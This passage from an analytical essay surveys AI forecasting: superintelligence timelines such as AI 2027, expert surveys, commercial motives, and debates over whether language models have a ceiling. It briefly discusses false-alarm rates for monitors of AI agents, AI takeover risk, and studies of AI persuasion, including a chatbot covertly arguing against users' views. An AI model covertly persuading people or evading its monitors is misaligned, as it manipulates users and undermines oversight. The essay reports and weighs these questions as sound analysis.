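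Generative systems also get far better feedback than predictive ones. A computer can check a proof or run code in seconds, so a model can make millions of attempts in training and learn from the successes. A lender has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and never learns what would have happened to the applicants it turned down. Generative systems also rarely have to produce one particular answer. A language model cannot reliably guess the next word a novelist will write, but many other words would do just as well. A system predicting whether a family will be evicted has to match a single outcome that has not happened yet.

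Some lessons from predictive AI carry over to generative AI. A chatbot, like the sepsis model, may perform worse in a user's workplace than in its developer's tests. The arithmetic of rare events also applies to software that monitors AI agents for dangerous behaviour. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, a monitor that catches every dangerous run and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about a hundred false alarms for each true one.

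### Limits on predicting people

The most important lesson for superintelligence is that if people's lives depend on accidents that have not happened yet, more intelligence will not make those accidents predictable. An AI's plan that required hundreds of people to react in particular ways over several years would probably go wrong, however clever it was.

Nobody knows how tight this limit is. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge worked from survey data, and an AI that could read people's messages, bank statements and medical records would know much more. An AI also doesn't need to foresee events to influence them. A strong chess player can beat a weaker one without predicting their moves, by responding well to each one. Unpredictability is therefore a good objection to scenarios in which a superintelligence works out the whole future in advance, but a much weaker one to scenarios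 in which it acts, watches what happens and adjusts.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this idea to forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, in a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this task, particularly humans who work in teams with simple software. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

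The prediction has held up so far for forecasting, though perhaps not for much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares language models' predictions of future events with those of superforecasters. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Extending the trend, it expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

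GPT-4.5 is now several generations old, so newer models may already have caught up with the superforecasters. That would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who said only that AI would not do meaningfully better. ForecastBench also mixes geopolitics with questions about share prices and economic statistics, and its superforecasters did not work in teams with their own software. A better test will be whether the models keep improving after they catch up. Their scores should level off near the superforecasters' if humans are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. Continued improvement well past that point would show that the limit was specific to humans.

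The evidence against the prediction about persuasion is stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These were trained humans, and a nearly threefold difference is meaningful, so people are evidently not close to the limit of persuasion in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was only about persuading people to act against their own interests. A donation costs the giver money, but many donors are glad to have given, and persuading someone to support a good cause is different from persuading them to empty their savings account for a stranger. The study doesn't quite test the prediction, though it comes closer than a survey of opinions would.

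In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. This gives little support to the fear that chatbots will covertly change users' beliefs, at least on a topic that may come up only now and then. But the experiment did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader, and neither study asked people to do something that would clearly harm them. The prediction that AI will be no better than a skilled human at getting people to do such things therefore remains untested.

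## Forecasts of superintelligence and the motives behind them

Nobody can check a forecast of superintelligence unless it specifies a system, a date and a probability. The claim that superintelligence is imminent specifies none of them. One way to make it testable is to pick a definition, such as the one in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, and take "imminent" to mean at least an even chance by the end of 2029. A forecast is overstated if its probability is higher than the evidence supports. Proving that usually takes a long record of a forecaster's predictions, in which, for example, events called 60% likely happened only 30% of the time.

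Some prominent forecasts are too vague to score. In the *State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich makes nine predictions for the coming year, the last of which is "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions every autumn, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that he doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how he could grade this one. Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was similarly vague. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells out what would count as success, and puts the chance of it at about 6%. By June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was expecting powerful AI in one to two years, which is later than early 2027.

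### Scoring a forecast

A good forecast spreads its probability over many years. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 (his median) and 75% by 2045. If 2027 ends without AGI, that will not refute him, because he gave that outcome a 75% chance, but it should change his median. Without the 25% he had placed on the years up to 2027, the midpoint of the remaining probability falls around 2039, about five years later, even if he has learned nothing except that AGI has not arrived yet.

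Suppose that one forecaster gives a 60% chance, and another 5%, to a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, depend on what happens:

| Outcome | Forecaster who said 60% | Forecaster who said 5% |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives in 2027 | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 | (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90 |
| It does not | (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 | (0 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.003 |

The sceptic put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher within the year at 5%, and the other forecaster put it at 60%. If the year passes without one, a reader who began by trusting both equally should favour the sceptic by about 70% to 30%, which is not enough to dismiss the other forecaster. If the system does arrive, trust should shift much further, to about 92% to 8% in favour of the forecaster who said 60%.

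Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, expects some people to declare everyone who worried about 2027 discredited if the year passes uneventfully. He compares those who worried to the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others thought Hillary Clinton was 99% certain to win. If Clinton had won, Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility. The comparison is fair, but bad forecasters can also use it as an easy excuse, since almost any failure is compatible with a probability below 100%. Forecasters who publish dated predictions about earlier steps, such as the automation of coding, give others more chances to find their errors.

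### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, founded the AI Futures Project to produce it and wrote it with co-authors including Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2026 and become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

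*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. The team did not think the scenario was the most likely course of events overall. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and says other team members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. He suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which would mean about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that fast.

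The two main forecasters' medians for AGI have moved a long way over the years. These figures come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026):

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
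| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had pushed back their dates. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The forecasters had moved their dates, but they objected that reporters were comparing an old mode with a new median. The medians in the table have moved back since April 2025 by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and about three and a half for Lifland.

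Most of the change came from a better model, not from disappointing progress in AI. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's forecasters say they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Lifland's range also remained very wide, with a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that this would take until after 2085.

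The forecast timelines shortened slightly in August 2026 and then sharply in November, after the research organisation METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. He, Lifland and their colleagues now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports these figures, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that had mastered research might still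 lack the data to master other fields.

To the group's credit, it publishes its forecasts and revises them both earlier and later. Musk, by contrast, has mostly moved his dates later, predicting AGI by 2025 and then by 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). But Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 mainly because of one report, which suggests the evidence only loosely constrains the date.

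Attempts to grade the scenario have produced very different results. Early in 2026 the group judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the speed-up of AI research, on which the whole scenario depends, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. If METR is right, that speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario by November. Either the speed-up grew very quickly in 2026 or nobody can yet measure it well.

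### Christiano, Hassabis and Legg

Paul Christiano used to be one of the more cautious forecasters among researchers who fear losing control of AI. He helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the 2023 interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

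In three public lectures in November 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. By that estimate, it is twice as likely that no such system will exist by late 2027 as that one will.

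Christiano concedes that there is no quantitative model behind such numbers and no set of similar past events to compare with. He expects a sudden acceleration mainly because of what happened in mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than in the previous decade. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he suggests that the same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but is messier and needs more compute for experiments. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most expect the worst risks to be a few years away, and it calls the idea of a government being overthrown by May 2027 an outlier.

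The founders of Google DeepMind forecast AGI, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis gave it about a 50% chance by 2030. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), even though his definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI", which would match what people can typically do, before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has held much the same view since around 2000, when he predicted AGI in the late 2020s based on the amount of computation the human brain performs. Most researchers at the time would have found the idea absurd.

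Some sceptics are now closer to these forecasters than they sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040. Both agree that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

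### Surveys of experts

Larger groups of experts give later dates. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest large survey in September 2026, though it collected the answers in December 2024. It invited researchers who had published at six leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people before 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in 2023. But Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the question through.

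In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a smaller panel of AI scientists, executives, economists and policy researchers when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Under the survey's strict definition, a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster said 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

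Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2039 falls to about 20% and does not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

These surveys are better evidence of what experts think than of what will happen. Both came before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and experts have already underestimated AI on some narrower questions. The same panel's median expert predicted that, by the end of 2026, AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR measured Anthropic's Mythos at just over three hours before the survey closed. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040.

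Both misses concern mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, so experts may have been less wrong about law or management. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and concludes that all have shortened their estimates in recent years, but none seems especially reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from the best-known timelines. His own 80% range for AGI runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*.

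### Failed predictions on both sides

People have predicted human-level AI since the field began. Herbert Simon, one of its founders and later a Nobel laureate in economics, made perhaps the most famous failed forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). Sceptics have made fewer failed forecasts, partly because they seldom give dates.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
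|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within 20 years | They still cannot |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will make radiologists unnecessary within five years | Hospitals still need them |
| Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | It was not |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI will write 90% of code by the end of 2025 | It did not, but by mid-2026 it wrote most of the code at major AI companies |
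| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Models have improved enormously since |
| Andrej Karpathy, 2025 | AGI is about a decade away, because agents are far from general ability | Not due until 2035, though agents have improved rapidly |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September 2026, including those of Hinton, Musk and Amodei, and counted four as misses. The one hit was the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. However, the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

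Amodei's forecast was wrong by months, while Simon's has been wrong for four decades. Simon was a brilliant insider who completely misjudged how hard the problem was, which is a good reason to distrust dates based on an insider's confidence. But he had no measured trends to work from, so his mistake gives little reason to doubt forecasts based on them.

The sceptics' claims are harder to grade. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus used Hinton's remarks about radiologists as an example of hype, and he was right that language models would go on making things up. But the title suggested that progress was about to stall, and it did not. Because he named no date or test, a defender can always say that the stall is still to come.

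Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, made his forecast in an October 2025 interview with Patel. FutureSearch (2025) reports that when asked what was holding agents back, he answered, "Actually making it work". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had worked on the timelines for *AI 2027*, took this as support for its own view that superhuman coding would take about three times as long as its co-authors expected. Agents have since become far more capable, so his forecast of a decade looks too long for much software work. It may still be about right for an agent that can replace an employee in any office.

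### Who gains from the warnings

Companies that sell AI benefit when people believe it is powerful, because investors pay more for their shares and customers worry about falling behind. Wladawsky-Berger quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may have "at least one eye on marketing". In a 2026 survey, AI specialists expected more economic growth from AI than economists, superforecasters or the public did. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, attributes this partly to "talking your own book", investors' slang for promoting what one already owns. Anthropic went public in November 2026, the same month as the most alarming forecasts.

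In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks calls Amodei's proposed rules "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making it too expensive for competitors to enter the market. Anthropic's framework would exempt small developers, so it is unlikely to keep start-ups out. It could still protect the leaders from companies trying to catch up, because the leaders could more easily afford to comply.

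Commercial interest explains claims of power better than claims of danger. A warning that a product might kill its users is poor advertising, even if it also implies that the product is impressive. Commercial interest is an even weaker explanation for the resignations of 2026. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in public but express fear in private. According to Zvi's *AI #195*, he pledged in November to donate his equity.

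The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of what staff believe. By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

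In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Axios reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Withholding those models would probably reduce the value of the employees' own shares. But the report doesn't establish how common the view is, and a story about models too powerful to release can also make a company look good. The same caution applies to interviews with twelve current and former laboratory staff by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), Palisade found them mainly through its own contacts. One of the twelve, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her.

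People who play down the danger have financial interests too. Jensen Huang says that a slowdown will not happen, and Nvidia, the company he co-founded, sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. LeCun's company will do better if investors lose faith in language models. Sacks is a venture capitalist. A financial stake is not enough to refute a claim, because both sides have one and they cannot both be wrong where they directly contradict each other.

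A forecaster's motive is a reason to look for independent evidence. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, so regulators require trials and judge the drug by the results. AI companies' claims vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone with a computer can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Anthropic's interest in the result does not matter. Its claims about the speed of its own research are much harder to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take part of the November forecasts on trust, and the company's motive is a good reason to be cautious about that part.

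Commercial interest may also explain some of the gap between the companies' forecasts and those of outsiders. Insiders have more to gain from short timelines, but they also see unreleased models, and we cannot tell from the gap alone which matters more. The trend toward shorter timelines is harder to explain this way. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed probably include relatively few from the leading companies, which now publish less, yet their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 19 years closer between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. AI researchers as a group also don't seem eager to promote their field regardless of the consequences. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

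## Whether language models have a ceiling

Most forecasts of superintelligence assume that language models, or systems built on them, will keep improving. Some well-known researchers think these systems will stop short of superintelligence because of limits that more compute and data cannot remove. The researchers made most of their arguments between 2022 and 2025, and some named tasks that language models did badly, which they attributed to built-in limits. Results from 2026 are therefore a good test of those arguments.

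### Errors that multiply

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of lecture slides, declared language models "doomed". Each token that a language model writes depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and that the answer can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

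With a 1% error rate per token, the chance that an answer contains no errors falls to a half after about 70 tokens and to 0.004% after 1,000. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem unfixable without a major redesign, and PPC Land reports that he made the same argument at New York University in September 2025.

The algebra is right, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and no way to recover from a mistake. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence was a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* The assumption about recovery matters more. People also make mistakes in long pieces of work, and they finish because they notice and fix them.

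Suppose instead that a program checks each step, such as a line of a proof, and the model redoes any step the program rejects. If the checker catches all but one in a thousand errors, only about one accepted step in 100,000 is wrong. A task of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 99% of the time, and the model has to redo only about ten of them. Worse checkers help much less:

| Share of errors the checker catches | Chance that all 1,000 steps are correct |
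|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

These figures assume that every retry has the same chance of success. A model that kept repeating the same mistake would get stuck, but it would rarely give a wrong answer.

The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines of Lean. If each line had carried a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrectable error, the chance of a correct proof would have been about one in 24 million. Lean made the proof possible by rejecting every step that did not follow. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments along the way, but only those that pass the check count. LeCun's argument therefore holds only where no good checker exists, which still includes most advice, strategy and writing.

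### Learning from text alone

LeCun also argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about how the world works. In his slides, he estimates that by the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 20 million bytes a second, or about 10^15 bytes in all. He put this at 50 times the text used to train a large language model. He wants to build world models that would simulate sequences of actions and select the one that best served a goal.

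LeCun has since given 30 trillion tokens as typical, and with that figure the ratio is under 20. Bytes are also a poor measure of knowledge, because one second of vision looks much like the next and people born blind learn to reason well. The argument is a better explanation of why robots are clumsy than of why a language model should fail at intellectual work.

In the same 2024 slides, LeCun says that language models are not good for reasoning, planning, mathematics, or using tools such as search engines and calculators. Language models now do all of these, some of them extremely well. He also points to driving and household chores, as he does again in the post that NDTV quotes, and that part of his list is still largely up to date.

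One of his technical objections was that a language model does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the question. Developers have since trained models to write out intermediate steps, which gives them more computation for harder questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, reliably gets such questions right.

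LeCun has changed his mind only a little. In March 2026 he granted that language models were becoming very good at code, but said they were "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. By June he allowed that better language models might be one path, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). In September he again said they were not a viable path. In The Decoder, the physicist Adam Brown, a Google researcher who debated him, compares next-token training to evolution, which also follows a very simple rule and produced human intelligence.

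### Recall and planning

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued that language models do not plan and instead perform a kind of approximate retrieval, piecing together plans that resemble ones in their training data. His group tested this with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves blocks one at a time to form a given set of stacks. The researchers then disguised the puzzle by replacing the names of the actions with unrelated words. The logic was unchanged, so a system that planned should have done about as well as before.

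In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati report that the best ordinary language model solved 63% of the plain puzzles, while none solved more than 5% of the disguised ones. But OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason in steps, solved 98% of the plain puzzles and 53% of the disguised ones. Kambhampati's group had found a real weakness, and training reduced it within about two years. o1-preview still did badly on puzzles that needed long plans.

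Kambhampati thought language models could be useful for planning. He proposed letting a model suggest plans and an external program check them, which is close to how Claude worked with Lean. That approach has done very well, but his claim about recall has held up less well, because there was no finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to retrieve. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* mentions a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, but it was incomplete and mathematicians had not yet checked it.

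A more modest version of the claim is that models only recombine known techniques. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. A model took a different route and found a proof less than a page long. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to unrelated problems. That is recombination, but as Sauer says, mathematicians also rely on a few tricks that they use repeatedly. Models have not yet founded a new field, though very few mathematicians ever do. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August that its model was not building new branches of mathematics.

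### Diminishing returns from scale

Marcus objects that making models larger brings smaller and smaller gains, and by November 2024 he was writing that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. In one sense, the returns had always been diminishing. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute^−0.05. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by only about 11%, and reducing it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase.

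However, a small improvement in predicting text can greatly improve what a model can do, so the formula cannot predict where ability will level off. Developers have also found other uses for compute, such as training models on problems with checkable answers and having them generate more reasoning before answering. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They may be right, since budgets cannot keep growing tenfold forever. But progress has also come from these other methods, and it has not stalled.

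### What the theorems on false statements prove

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with complete confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Two mathematical results are often said to show that this is unavoidable. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model and the truth as computable functions from questions to answers, where the truth function gives the one correct answer to each question. It proves that for every such model, however long it is trained, there is some truth function for which the model answers infinitely many questions wrongly.

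The proof defines the correct answers so that the model gets them wrong. It numbers all the states that the model passes through in training, and all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to the hundredth question as something that none of the first hundred states would output, and does the same for every other question. Each state is therefore wrong about the question with the same number and every later question.

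The proof is valid, but its conclusion is rather weak. The truth that a model gets wrong depends on the model, and nothing shows that it is one anyone cares about. The theorem covers every computable system that learns only from examples, so it applies to LeCun's world models as much as to language models. Xu and colleagues say it does not apply once a model gets information in other ways, for instance from a database or a calculator. Being wrong infinitely often also need not mean being wrong often. A model that failed only on questions more than a million words long could be wrong infinitely often, but nobody asks such questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) is a reply to such theorems.

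Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, prove something more practical about models that have been through only the first stage of training. They compare writing a correct answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid, and show that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid and wrong answers, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and its training text. Both terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model cannot judge dates it has not seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

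The result does not extend to finished products. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have been through only the first stage of training. A system that looked up answers in a reliable database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. They blame the persistence of hallucinations mainly on benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only raise the score. If a wrong answer lost nine points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure.

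Some of this theory counts true statements as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, a "fact" is whatever belongs to the collection of documents the model is learning to imitate. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, so a correct new proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a hallucination. None of these theorems limits how capable a language model can become.

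### The mathematics of 2026

AI's mathematical results have accumulated quickly since mid-2025, when models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Fortune (2026). These are some of the best known from 2026, several of which AI systems reached together with mathematicians:

| Month | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart | False |
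| July | The Jacobian conjecture in algebra | False in three or more dimensions |
| September | Whether the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds | They can, with an outside force |
| November | The same question with no outside force | They still can |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis | True |
| November | Whether VP equals VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | They differ |

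On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results at once, produced by a model it had given about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the problems, but no human mathematician could have done anything similar.

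djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. People often suspect that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching until something works. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

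A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that its successors will fail too. In August, three months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it improved a related result. That month, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

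Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it brings AGI closer. He points out that Alpöge guided Claude for months, though Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Marcus also compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue, whose 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov did not generalise to much else. However, Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers legal questions.

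Marcus's best point is that mathematics has Lean and its library, mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years, while medicine and business have nothing like it. He predicted in 2024 that methods relying on formal checks would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most afraid of superintelligence, makes a similar distinction. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky thinks that includes AI research, while Marcus stresses how much it excludes.

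### Unfamiliar games

If language models could only recall their training data, they should do badly at tasks unlike anything in it. The ARC-AGI tests, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are meant to measure performance on such tasks. ARC-AGI-2 consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the solver must discover the rules and the goal by playing. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

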